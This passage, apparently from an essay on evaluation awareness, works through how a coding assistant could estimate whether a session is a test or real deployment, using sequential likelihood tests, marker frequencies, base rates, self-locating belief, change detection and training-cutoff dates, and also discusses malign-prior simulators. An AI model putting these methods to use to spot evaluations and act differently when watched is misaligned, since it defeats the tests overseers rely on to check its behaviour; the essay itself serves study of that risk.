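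Defenders reply that influencing a process can be much easier than running it. Someone on a panel of ten expert advisers can guess how a government will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government and the other nine advisers. This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that influence is easier in some cases. The inhabitants would have to predict particular decisions in another universe well enough to know which false prediction would help them, while simulating a world that may be trying to simulate theirs. Nobody has shown in detail that this is possible.

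### The cost of finding the target

Even if the inhabitants can do all this, their program still has to compete with the honest one. The honest program needs the laws of our universe and a description of where in it to find the observations. That description has to pick out one spot from among the interiors of stars, clouds of dust and everything else. The inhabitants care only about spots where someone is making an important decision with the universal prior. This gives them a much shorter list to choose from, so each target on the list takes fewer bits to specify. Their program comes out ahead if

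bits saved on the target > bits spent on the inhabitants' universe.

Xu guesses that the inhabitants could consider only one in a million to one in a billion universes, because the others use versions of the prior that give the inhabitants' own universe little weight. He also guesses that only one decision in a thousand matters to them. Together, this gives their program an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. But specifying the inhabitants' universe takes 80 bits at his lowest estimate of 10 bytes, so their program still has a disadvantage of at least 40 bits, which makes the odds against it about a trillion to one.

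Xu still thinks the inhabitants would probably control a significant share of the prediction, partly because he supposes that the learner's observations contain at least a megabyte of information showing that it is making an important decision with a particular version of the prior. A universe takes only 1,000 bytes by comparison. But the savings in description length need not reach a megabyte, because the honest program can compute the observations from the laws, the starting state and the location. Choosing one cubic millimetre and one second from the history of the observable universe takes roughly 360 bits. Describing how a sensor turns events into data would take additional bits, as would choosing from a larger or branching universe.

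A saving of 360 bits would be enough to offset a universe that takes 10 or 16 bytes (80 or 128 bits) to describe, but far too small to offset one that takes 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits). The argument therefore depends on a few quantities that nobody knows how to measure, and plausible guesses about them lead to opposite conclusions.

The essay *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes another version, from Wei Dai, that needs only one set of physical laws. Dai imagines a civilisation in a universe with the same physics as the learner's but a different starting state. It builds a trillion copies of the learner's world, each with hidden machinery for intervening at a crucial moment. If each copy is about as easy to specify as the original, the copies together get far more weight than the original. This assumes that civilisations like the learner's fairly often build such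 copies. It also depends on how a learner should count simulated and real instances of itself, which the next section discusses.

If years go by and nobody intervenes, the learner should become less worried. The essay argues that it would eventually learn that it is not in that kind of simulation, since moments simple enough to describe become rarer over time. Dai replies that the simulators could abandon each copy after intervening and start a new one from the current state of the undisturbed world. An uneventful past would then never be evidence against being in such a simulation. This is the problem of step T again, except that the simulators keep moving T.

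### Whether it is an error at all

If the universal prior is the right way to weigh hypotheses, and it gives high weight to simulators who intervene, then perhaps the learner is right to expect them. On this view, the learner has drawn a surprising conclusion from its evidence rather than fallen victim to an attack, and we should draw the same conclusion.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* began from this view and then partly gave it up. The learner's designers know that its observations feed a computer that makes decisions, but the universal prior leaves this out. Under the prior, the observations could just as easily have come from inside a star. Their actual source therefore looks like a remarkable coincidence, and any hypothesis that explains it gains weight, such as one with simulators who are interested in decision makers. But there is no coincidence to explain,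 because anything that reasons about the universe has to be somewhere that reasoning takes place. The essay compares the mistake to arguing from "I think" to the existence of a God who takes a personal interest in thinkers.

This seems to be the best answer to the question, and it also suggests a repair. If the honest program could start from the fact that a decision maker is receiving the observations, it would get much of the saving that gave the inhabitants their advantage, while their program would still have to specify their universe. The repair would help less against Dai's trillion copies, which get most of their weight from their number.

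The essay concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, because the argument that it is malign needs so many things to be true at once. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, have computing power to spare and contain beings who care about events in other universes. Each is possible, but there is little evidence that all of them are true together.

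In the discussion that followed, one commenter proposed avoiding the problem by restricting the learner to programs below a fixed length and running time. The learner would make few errors compared with any efficient predictor of that size, and the limits would exclude programs that simulate whole universes. Another commenter replied that the search might instead find a compact predictor with goals of its own, which could predict accurately until a false prediction served those goals. The error bound would not rule this out because it does not restrict when errors occur.

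## How much evidence separates a test from deployment

Most of the reasoners in the last section had to guess what their makers were like. The coding assistant has read about both tests and working engineers, so it may have a good idea of what each regime looks like. Suppose it knows exactly how often every cue occurs in each. It can then calculate a likelihood ratio for anything it sees, but it still has to know how many observations it needs and what odds to start from. (A model that has never seen deployment cannot calculate these ratios, a case that the next section covers.)

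### Deciding when to stop

The statistician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem in quality control. An inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods could decide in advance to examine 500 items, but this wastes time if the first twenty are all broken. In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) proposed stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide.

In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the inspector keeps a running likelihood ratio and multiplies it by the ratio for each new item. If the result reaches an upper threshold A, the inspector rejects the batch. If it falls to a lower threshold B, the inspector accepts the batch. If it stays between the two, the inspector examines another item.

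The thresholds control the error rates. Every sequence of items that ends at the upper threshold is at least A times as probable from a bad batch as from a good one. For a bad batch, the probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1, so for a good batch they add up to at most 1/A. With A = 99, the inspector wrongly rejects at most about 1 percent of good batches, however many items the test takes.

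On a logarithmic scale, the running ratio becomes a running total, and each observation moves it up or down by one step. The average step is the KL divergence, by definition. If the observations are independent, the total after n of them is on average n times the KL divergence. Wald showed that a similar rule holds at the moment of stopping, even though the evidence itself decides when that moment comes. In the form used by *Almost optimal sequential tests of discrete composite hypotheses* (2012),

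average evidence at stopping = KL divergence × average number of observations.

When the test stops, the evidence is roughly the logarithm of the threshold, so the test's expected length is about that logarithm divided by the KL divergence. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that any other test with error rates at least as low needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

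### One marker and ten

Suppose that a marker, such as a placeholder file path, appears in 6 percent of the messages in tests and 2 percent of those in deployment. (These numbers are invented.) A message with the marker triples the odds of a test. A message without it multiplies the odds by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, so about 26 messages without the marker cancel one that has it. In a test, the average gain per message is

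0.06 × ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) = 0.0267 nats.

A nat is the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Moving from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99, or 4.60 nats, which the assistant would need about 172 messages to gather. With ten independent markers of this kind, it would gather evidence ten times as fast.

| Starting odds of a test | Evidence needed to reach 99 to 1 | Messages with one marker | Messages with ten independent markers |
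|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 4.60 nats | 172 | 17 |
| 1 to 10 | 6.90 nats | 258 | 26 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 11.50 nats | 430 | 43 |

Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000 instead of even odds makes the wait only two and a half times as long, because the number of messages needed depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. If the session is real, each message adds an average of 0.0189 nats of evidence for deployment, so moving from even odds to 99 to 1 in favour of deployment takes about 244 messages. This is slower than identifying a test because the absence of a rare marker is only weak evidence of deployment.

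These are averages, and single sessions vary a lot. After 172 messages of a test, the assistant has seen about ten markers on average, but in about one test in ten it has seen six or fewer and thinks deployment is more likely. The formula also assumes that the total stops exactly at the threshold. *Wald-Kernel* (2015) explains that this is nearly true when single steps are small compared with the thresholds. Here one marker adds 1.10 nats, about a quarter of the distance from even odds to 99 to 1, so the total usually jumps past the threshold, which can raise the average by as many as 41 messages.

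Stopping early still greatly reduces the number of messages needed. An assistant that had to fix the number in advance would need about 480 to keep both kinds of error near 1 percent.

The gap between the two frequencies matters most in the calculation. When the frequencies are close, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, according to an approximation in *Sequential algorithms for testing identity and closeness of distributions* (2022). If the testers cut the marker's frequency from 6 to 4 percent, the assistant needs about 580 messages instead of 172. At 3 percent it needs about 2,070, and few sessions are that long.

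### Correlated cues

The figure of 17 messages depends on the ten markers being independent once the regime is fixed, but real cues often have a common cause. If a testing team builds all its folders from one template, the placeholder paths, tidy file names and identical creation dates appear together.

In the extreme case, ten markers that always appear together provide only as much evidence as one, so the assistant again needs 172 messages. If it treats the markers as independent, it will also be badly overconfident. Multiplying ten likelihood ratios of 3 gives 59,049, but the true ratio for the whole group is 3. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, the assistant would be 98 percent sure of a test after one such message, when it should be 0.3 percent sure.

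Partial correlation can also be expensive. For k equally informative cues whose values follow bell curves, with the same correlation r between every pair, the evidence equals that of

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent cues. With a correlation of 0.3, ten cues are worth 2.7 independent ones. If we apply this roughly to the markers, the assistant needs about 64 messages instead of 17. Adding more cues hardly helps, since even a thousand would be worth no more than 3.3.

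Messages can be correlated with each other too. Suppose a template decides at the start of a session whether to put the marker in every message or in none. Later messages then repeat what the first one showed, so the session yields an average of 0.0267 nats however long it runs. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that without independence, a test with two thresholds, such as Wald's, is in general no longer the best. In this example, an assistant that has read the first message gains nothing by waiting for the total evidence to reach a threshold.

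However, correlation sometimes adds evidence. Suppose two markers each appear in half of all messages, both in tests and in deployment, so that neither is informative alone. If they always appear together in tests and never together in deployment, a single message is enough to distinguish the two. The assistant would have to know about the combination, and networks can be slow to learn such combinations, as the experiments with five merged processes showed.

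### From a detection score to a belief

Researchers usually measure how well a model recognises tests by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real session. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best model measured by Li and colleagues reached 0.89, but this does not mean that 89 percent of the sessions it labels as tests are tests.

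Turning an AUROC into a belief takes an assumption about the scores. The simplest is that they follow a bell curve in each regime, with the same spread and different averages. If the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. An AUROC of 0.89 gives a d of 1.73. If the model flags every session that scores above the midpoint between the two averages, it flags 81 percent of tests and 19 percent of real sessions. A flag therefore carries a likelihood ratio of about 4.2.

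If half of all sessions are tests, 81 percent of the sessions the model flags are tests. If only one in 1,000 is a test, 100,000 sessions include 100 tests and 99,900 real sessions. The model flags 81 of the tests and about 19,300 of the real sessions, so about 0.4 percent of flagged sessions are tests.

A stricter threshold helps only somewhat. If the model flags just the 1 percent of real sessions that look most like tests, it catches 28 percent of tests, and a flagged session has a 2.7 percent chance of being a test. At this base rate, only about one test in 1,100 scores high enough that the session is at least as likely to be a test as a real one.

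The result depends heavily on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that 78 percent of tests contain a folder name that never occurs in deployment, and that everything else looks the same in both regimes. The AUROC is again 0.89, since the model ranks 78 percent of tests above every deployment session and guesses on the other 22 percent. But a session with the folder name is certain to be a test, even if only one session in a million is. Two models with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in how likely the sessions they flag are to be tests.

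Li and colleagues chose the AUROC partly because it doesn't depend on the base rate, which here is the share of tests in the sample. That makes it good for comparing models, but ignoring the base rate can lead to large errors when interpreting flagged cases. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows this with a detector applied to three pools of cases connected with economic announcements. Every case in the first pool was genuine, as were 82 percent in the second. Across these two pools, an average of 95.5 percent of flagged cases were genuine. In the third pool, where only 10.5 percent of all cases were genuine, the figure was 18.3 percent. Bayes' theorem, using the third pool's base rate, predicted 17.7 percent.

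### What to count

To use Bayes' theorem, an assistant therefore needs to know what share of its situations are tests, but it is not obvious what counts as a situation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a coding assistant that a company runs on 1,000 tests and then uses 10,000 times. If each conversation is a situation, 1 in 11, or 9 percent, is a test. In a simpler version of the paper's model, the company tests one copy of the system and deploys a second, so if each copy is a situation, half are tests.

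Philosophers know this difficulty from older puzzles about probability. *Against Self-Location* (2024) points out that if we assign equal probabilities to all outcomes, the answer depends on how we divide them up. Suppose there are 1,000 tests of 50 messages each and 10,000 real sessions of five messages each. Both groups then contain 50,000 messages, so counting by message also gives a probability of one half.

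Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify what the assistant knows. If it is reading the first message of a session, it should count first messages, of which 1,000 are in tests and 10,000 in deployment. If it is reading the twentieth, it must be in a test, because no real session in this example lasts that long. Counting by copy seems wrong for an assistant that remembers nothing between sessions, because the question of whether it is being tested arises 10,000 times for the deployed copy and 1,000 times for the tested copy.

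Another option is to count only the decisions that matter. In the earlier example of replayed logs, one real session in 10,000 offered an opportunity to delete customer records, and so did half of the tests. With the company's numbers, tests contain 500 such opportunities and deployment contains one, so an assistant that can delete the records should be 99.8 percent sure it is in a test. This is the same calculation as counting by conversation, where the prior odds of a test are 1 to 10, the opportunity has a likelihood ratio of 5,000, and the product is 500 to 1. The assistant would be wrong only if it counted the opportunity in the base rate and then used it again as evidence.

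### Sharing belief among indistinguishable situations

This counting assumes that the assistant should give equal probability to every situation that looks the same from inside. The philosopher Adam Elga defends that assumption in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). In his story, Dr. Evil is planning to destroy the Earth from a moon base when he receives a truthful message that a duplicate of him, with the same memories and experiences, is in a replica of the base and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think there is a 50% chance that he is the duplicate.

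His principle covers only situations that feel the same and belong to the same possible world. It does not require anyone to give even odds to being a brain in a vat, because a world with such a brain is a different world from the one we think we live in. The assistant's tests and real sessions belong to the same world if the company runs both.

In Elga's argument, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that lands heads 10 percent of the time. On waking, Al and the duplicate should each think heads has a probability of 10 percent, since the coin had no effect on the duplication. If one of them then learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, Elga claims that his probability for heads should stay at 10 percent. Elga compares this with an experiment in which the coin decides who wakes up, Al on heads and the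 duplicate on tails. Whoever wakes up already knew that somebody would, so he learns nothing about the coin by waking.

If a is Al's probability of being Al, the new fact gives odds for heads of

0.1 × a to 0.9 × (1 − a).

These odds equal 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent, only if a is one half. By the same algebra, someone who thought he was probably Al would take waking up as evidence for heads, so the claim that waking is uninformative may already assume what Elga wants to prove. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) calls his reasoning circular for this kind of reason, but accepts the principle itself as reasonable.

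Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the principle because it derives a precise probability from ignorance. A roulette player has good reasons to give each slot the same probability, but nobody has comparable reasons to assign a precise probability to a given copper price in twenty years. Weatherson thinks Al's question is more like the one about copper. Symmetry requires Al to treat the two possibilities alike, but he could do so by giving each a range, such as 20 to 80 percent. Weatherson also describes a case with infinitely many duplicates, in which equal probabilities would all have to be zero and so could not add up to one.

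The infinite case does not affect an assistant with 11,000 sessions. If the assistant knows the company's numbers, its position is fairly close to the roulette player's. If it reports the same probability of a test in all 11,000 indistinguishable sessions, one in 11 is the only figure that matches the actual share of tests. Weatherson's objection is much stronger when the assistant does not know the numbers, which is the usual case. If the share of tests could be anything from one in 1,000 to one in two, then after a flag from the detector described above, the probability of a test could be anything from 0.4 to 81 percent, and the principle gives the assistant no reason to choose a particular value in that range.

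Nick Bostrom uses a similar principle in his argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. He holds that if some share of observers with experiences like ours are simulated, we should give that share as our probability of being simulated. He compares this to assigning a 60 percent probability to having a stretch of DNA that 60 percent of people carry and that has no visible effect. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, replies that the comparison works only if nothing we observe favours one answer. If something does, we should update on it as usual.

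Birch also questions where the share comes from. Bostrom relies on evidence about what computers can do, but if we are simulated, that evidence concerns simulated computers. Birch changes the DNA example so that only people without the DNA can trust the published figure. It is then unclear what someone who reads "60 percent" should believe. The assistant faces the same problem if it reads a note in its session that only one session in 1,000 is a test, because in a test the note may be part of the set-up. Figures from its training data are safer to rely on, since nobody wrote those documents for the current session.

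### Models that may never be released

Elga's principle applies within one possible world, but the assistant may not know whether its developers will ever deploy it. Suppose they run 1,000 tests and then have an even chance of scrapping the assistant or releasing it for 10,000 uses. What probability should the assistant give to being in deployment?

Philosophers debate this using the case of Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and cannot remember any earlier waking. "Thirders" give heads a probability of one third, because one in three wakings across the two outcomes follows heads. "Halfers" keep it at one half. In the assistant's case, a thirder weights each outcome by its number of sessions, which gives an average of 1,000 tests and 5,000 real uses, and so an 83 percent probability of deployment. A halfer keeps the chance of release at one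 half and multiplies it by 10/11, the share of sessions that are real uses if the assistant is released, which gives 45 percent.

The choice matters less than it seems because real sessions differ in their details. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that most of the proposed methods agree when an agent never faces the same information twice in one course of events. Suppose the assistant reads a message with an unusual typo. That exact message is 11 times as likely to appear somewhere among 11,000 sessions as among 1,000, so seeing it raises the probability of release from 1/2 to 11/12. Multiplying by 10/11 gives 83 percent, which is the thirder's answer. One version of halfing gives the same answer, but another, single halfing, still gives 45 percent.

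Elga was uneasy that, under his principle, the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats that share his experiences and will suffer if they surrender, and his opponents could respond with thousands of their own. Developers could do something similar more easily. If they ran 990,000 indistinguishable tests alongside the 10,000 real uses, the assistant should be 99 percent sure in every session, including the real ones, that it is being tested.

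### When the regimes look the same

The absence of an obvious cue can itself be evidence about whether a session is a test. Kovařík and colleagues describe an agent that sometimes finds a "smoking gun", something that occurs only in tests or only in deployment. Suppose 90 percent of real sessions contain proof that they are real, and no test contains proof that it is a test. A session without proof is then ten times as probable in a test as in deployment. If there is one test for every ten real sessions, an assistant that finds no proof should consider test and deployment equally likely.

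If a test and deployment are indistinguishable to the assistant, even the absence of cues is no evidence, and its probability of being in a test should equal the base rate. With the company's numbers, that is 9 percent at both the first message and the five hundredth. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* moves toward this equivalence by testing models on a representative sample of real conversations, which avoids most of the cues.

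Some sessions may still seem artificial to a model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that if tests and deployment contain the same mix of tasks, a task that makes a model suspicious in a test will probably make it just as suspicious in deployment. The model would be misreading the evidence, but its suspicion would not distinguish tests from deployment. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that lasting doubt of this kind might be useful, since a deployed system that thinks it may still be in a test environment could behave with more humility.

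## Noticing that the data have changed

The calculations in the last section assumed that the assistant knew how often each cue occurs in tests and in deployment. But an assistant fresh from training has never seen deployment. Suppose that commands finished within a second in all its training sessions and now take a minute. It could conclude that something has changed, that the machine has become slower, or that the assistant itself is now in deployment.

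An agent needs only a good record of the old data to conclude that something has changed. To work out what changed, it also needs either enough new data to find the difference or a list of likely differences to check. It can conclude that it is in deployment only if it knows how deployment differs from everything else that could be new, such as a test on a slow machine or another stage of training. Statisticians have good methods for detecting a change, and some of these also help to identify it, but none can show that the change is due to deployment.

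### Comparing two batches

The classifier two-sample test compares a batch of old observations with a batch of new ones. In the version analysed in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), the tester labels every old observation 0 and every new one 1, shuffles them together and sets some aside. The tester then trains a classifier on the rest to guess which batch an observation came from, and measures its accuracy on the observations set aside. If both batches came from the same process, the labels are arbitrary, so the accuracy should be close to 50 percent.

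The last step is to check whether luck could explain the result. For n held-out observations, half of them old and half new, the standard error of the accuracy of random guessing is 1/(2√n). With 400 observations this is 2.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 56 percent is 6 points above chance, or 2.4 standard errors. Random guessing would reach that accuracy less than 1 percent of the time.

The accuracy also gives a lower bound on the size of the change. The best possible guesser is right with probability one half plus half the total variation distance, so a true accuracy of 56 percent implies a distance of at least 0.12.

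Small changes are easy to miss. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 56 percent would detect the change in about 78 percent of such tests, if the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A classifier with a true accuracy of 52 percent would detect it in only 20 percent, and the tester would need about 3,600 held-out observations to reach 78 percent. A classifier may also be too simple to learn the difference, so a result near 50 percent does not prove that nothing has changed.

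If the classifier succeeds, the tester can look at which features it used and which observations it was most confident about. This helps identify what changed. For example, if the classifier relies almost entirely on the time each command takes, the machine has probably become slower.

Developers who keep logs can run this test easily, but the assistant can't. It no longer has its training sessions, only what its weights retained from them, and the only new session it can usually see is the current one.

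### Watching for the moment of change

When observations arrive one at a time, an observer may want to notice a change soon after it happens. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, does this by keeping a running total of evidence. It allows for a change at any point in the sequence, whereas Wald's test compares two hypotheses about the whole sequence.

Suppose that 10 percent of commands fail before the change and 30 percent fail after it. Each failure adds ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10 nats, to the total, and each success subtracts 0.25. If the total would fall below zero, the observer sets it to zero. The observer raises an alarm when the total reaches ln 100, or 4.61. If the total starts at zero, two failures, a success and three more failures take it to 1.10, 2.20, 1.95, 3.04, 4.14 and 5.24, so the observer raises the alarm at the sixth command.

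Resetting the total greatly shortens the delay between the change and the alarm. Before the change, each command lowers the total by an average of 0.116 nats, so without resets it would be around −116 after 1,000 commands. If the change came then, each later command would raise the total by an average of only 0.154 nats, and the alarm would come about 790 commands after the change. With resets, it comes about 30 commands after the change.

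A false alarm will happen eventually if the observer watches for long enough. With this threshold, the first one comes after at least 100 commands on average. Raising that figure to 10,000 only doubles the delay in detecting a real change, to about 60 commands. But Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that an average can be misleading. A procedure may have a long average wait and still be quite likely to raise a false alarm early, if it runs for a very long time in the remaining cases.

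The assistant's main problem is the 30 percent figure. From training, the assistant can learn that 10 percent of commands fail, but not how many will fail after a change it has never seen.

### Betting that nothing has changed

Conformal test martingales avoid this problem because they do not require the observer to know the old distribution or the new one. They assume only that the observations are exchangeable while nothing changes, meaning that every order of the same observations is equally probable. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) explains how to use these martingales to decide when a prediction model needs retraining.

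The observer scores each observation, for example by how far the model's prediction missed. It then calculates p, the share of all scores so far that are lower than the newest one, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, so p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The observer then bets against this. Starting with a stake of 1, the observer might multiply it by 1 + (p − 0.5) after each observation. A score near the top of the ranking multiplies the stake by about 1.5, and one near the bottom halves it. The average multiplier is 1 if nothing has changed, so the bet is fair. If a change makes high scores common, the stake grows. (Vovk and colleagues divide the stake between bets on high values, bets on low values and no bet.)

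A fair bet cannot make money on average, whatever rule the observer uses to stop. If an observer starts with a stake of 1 and stops when it reaches 100, the average final stake is at least 100 times the chance of reaching 100. That average cannot exceed 1, so the chance is at most 1 percent. An observer who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent risk of a false alarm, however long the stream runs.

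Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red wines. With the alarm threshold set at 100, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 red wines, depending on the model and the score. The fastest score was the distance to the most similar white wine in the training data, and the slowest was one model's absolute error. The guarantee against false alarms holds for any score, but detecting a change quickly requires a good guess about what will change.

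In some runs the stake stopped growing after a while. Each new wine's rank depends on all the wines so far, so once there were enough red ones, red became "a new normal". An agent that is slow to notice that it has been deployed could get used to the deployment data in the same way.

The stake also tends to shrink while nothing changes, which causes the same delay as a running total without resets. Vovk and colleagues therefore combined their bets with CUSUM. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the older methods can still be slow, and that plain betting's delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period before the change. Their own method starts a new bet at every observation. Its delay is roughly the logarithm of the quiet period's length, divided by the KL divergence between the new data and the old, and they prove that no method can do better in the long run. In one simulation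 with a late change, it detected the change about 350 times faster than plain betting.

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for wines in random order, but not for messages in a coding session, where the first message sets the task and later ones refer back to it. A bet on the order of messages could therefore win even in an ordinary session. The method is better suited to a series of whole sessions, which an assistant without memory between sessions never sees.

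### Judging a single input

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends these martingales for detecting changes in a process over time, and treats screening for individual odd items as a separate task. In one version of that screening task, called out-of-distribution detection, a system trained only on familiar data must decide whether a new input comes from a different distribution. An assistant that has only one session to judge from faces the same task.

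Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when a system can learn to detect unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest error its classifiers allow for every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration. They proved that detection is not learnable if all combinations are possible. One reason is that familiar and foreign data can overlap. If a folder called "app" occurs in both, the best guess depends on how often it occurs in each, and a system cannot learn from its training data how often it occurs in foreign data.

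They also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and foreign data do not overlap. A finite sample always leaves gaps, and a gap may contain either foreign data or familiar data that the sample missed. But they found conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when foreign images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style.

Later work has confirmed these results and made them more precise. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the 2022 paper, proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed that detection may not be learnable even when familiar and foreign data don't overlap and the learner can use any classifier and any number of examples. This disproved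 a conjecture from the 2022 paper. They also found more cases where detection is learnable, such as when a known minimum distance separates familiar from foreign data, although the number of examples needed may not be known in advance. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector, there is some foreign distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing.

These theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of foreign data. A language model may still be able to detect the particular kind it meets in deployment, because it may have read a good deal about that kind.

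### Why foreign data can look more likely

A model trained on familiar data can assign higher probability to unfamiliar data, so the obvious test, checking how probable an input is under such a model, can fail badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. A model needs fewer bits to encode an image when it assigns that image a higher likelihood. New animal and vehicle photographs took an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value, while house numbers took only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 such values, so the model gave a typical house number a likelihood around 2^3,300 times higher than a typical new photograph of an animal or vehicle.

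A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. It is about a trillion times more probable than any particular sequence with 80 heads and 20 tails. But so many sequences have roughly 80 heads that nearly all real ones do, and anyone who saw 100 heads should suspect a different coin. Similarly, a model can assign a very high probability to each of many simple images even if its training data contained hardly any of them.

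*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure to using only half of the likelihood ratio. A model of familiar data estimates how probable an input would be if it were familiar, but detection also requires an estimate of how probable it would be if it were foreign. A better model of the familiar data may therefore be a worse detector. When the researchers deliberately made one such model less accurate, it detected foreign images better.

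The problem remains for images. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, proposes reducing it by distorting inputs more the less they resemble a stored set of familiar ones. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) avoids relying on one overall likelihood and judges inputs in batches. However, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, found that the problem is rare in tables. Across 47 tabular datasets, simple likelihood had the highest average AUROC of any method they tried, at 0.86. They attribute this rarity to tables having fewer values per item and weaker correlations between those values.

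A coding session is more like an image than a table because it contains thousands of tokens that depend heavily on each other. The assistant could find a short, tidy test folder very easy to predict even if it had never seen one like it. Low surprise would then be poor evidence that the session resembles its training data.

### From "changed" to "deployed"

If the assistant has correctly established that a session is unlike its training, the likelihood ratio for deployment depends on how often real sessions and tests are unfamiliar in this way. A new benchmark is also unlike the training data, and testers often write unusual tasks on purpose. If, for illustration, 60 percent of tests and 20 percent of real sessions contained an unfamiliar kind of task, unfamiliarity would favour a test by a factor of 3. With one test for every ten real sessions, an unfamiliar task would raise the probability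 of a test from 9 to 23 percent.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that many of the risks its researchers test for arise only in high-stakes tasks, which developers probably do not yet give to models in deployment. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect a test when given such a task.

Knowing what changed helps the assistant only if it also knows which changes deployment brings. Slow commands might come from a customer's old server or from a testing team running a thousand sessions at once. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several statistics to try to identify the kind of change in a set of images, but no such statistic could show what a coding session is for.

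Training a model on examples of foreign data helps it recognise only foreign data similar to those examples. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to sort images into keyboards, porcupines and "other", using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". It later recognised bottles and cans as "other", but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes it knew. A model that learned about deployment from a few examples of customer chats might likewise fail to recognise an automated coding job as deployment.

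### Dates as evidence of deployment

The date is one difference the assistant can expect, because its training text ends at a cutoff and deployment comes later. If the training text ends in June and a message mentions the result of an election held that November, the message cannot have come from that text. Such results are harder to fake than a messy folder or a typing error, because nobody can reliably include them in training data before they happen.

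But a late date mainly rules out the original training text. Developers also run tests after the cutoff, and some go on testing a model after its release. An early date can be stronger evidence, because no real session takes place before the cutoff. If the clock on the assistant's machine shows a date from two years before its training text ends, then either the clock is wrong or the session is not deployment. (Old files are much weaker evidence, since working engineers have plenty of them.)

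To use dates, a model needs some idea of where its own knowledge ends. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that language models can distinguish events before their cutoff from later ones. Probes on the models' activations did so with 90 percent accuracy. If a probe makes both kinds of mistake equally often, each event it marks as "future" multiplies the odds of a date after the cutoff by 9. The activations therefore contained this information, but a model might not use it to work out its regime.

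van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's sense of the present more directly. They gave models the words "In 2019 there", with many different years, and recorded whether "was" or "will" and similar verbs were more probable next. The year in which past tense gave way to present or future was the model's implied current year. Across 13 models without later training in following instructions, it differed from the cutoff year by about 10 months on average. It was too early for eight of the models and too late for only one. Such a model could mistake news from the last year of its own training for news from the future.

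The same study found that the year a model states can conflict with the year its verbs imply. When the researchers put a target year in the instructions of a small model trained to use such notes, it named that year correctly for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, but its verbs implied the right year only 1.7 percent of the time. Results for larger models varied, but even the best of those tested, Qwen3.5-27B, changed its verbs correctly for only 53 percent of target years, although it always named the right one. So a model may state the date it has been given and still use language as if the date were close to its training cutoff.

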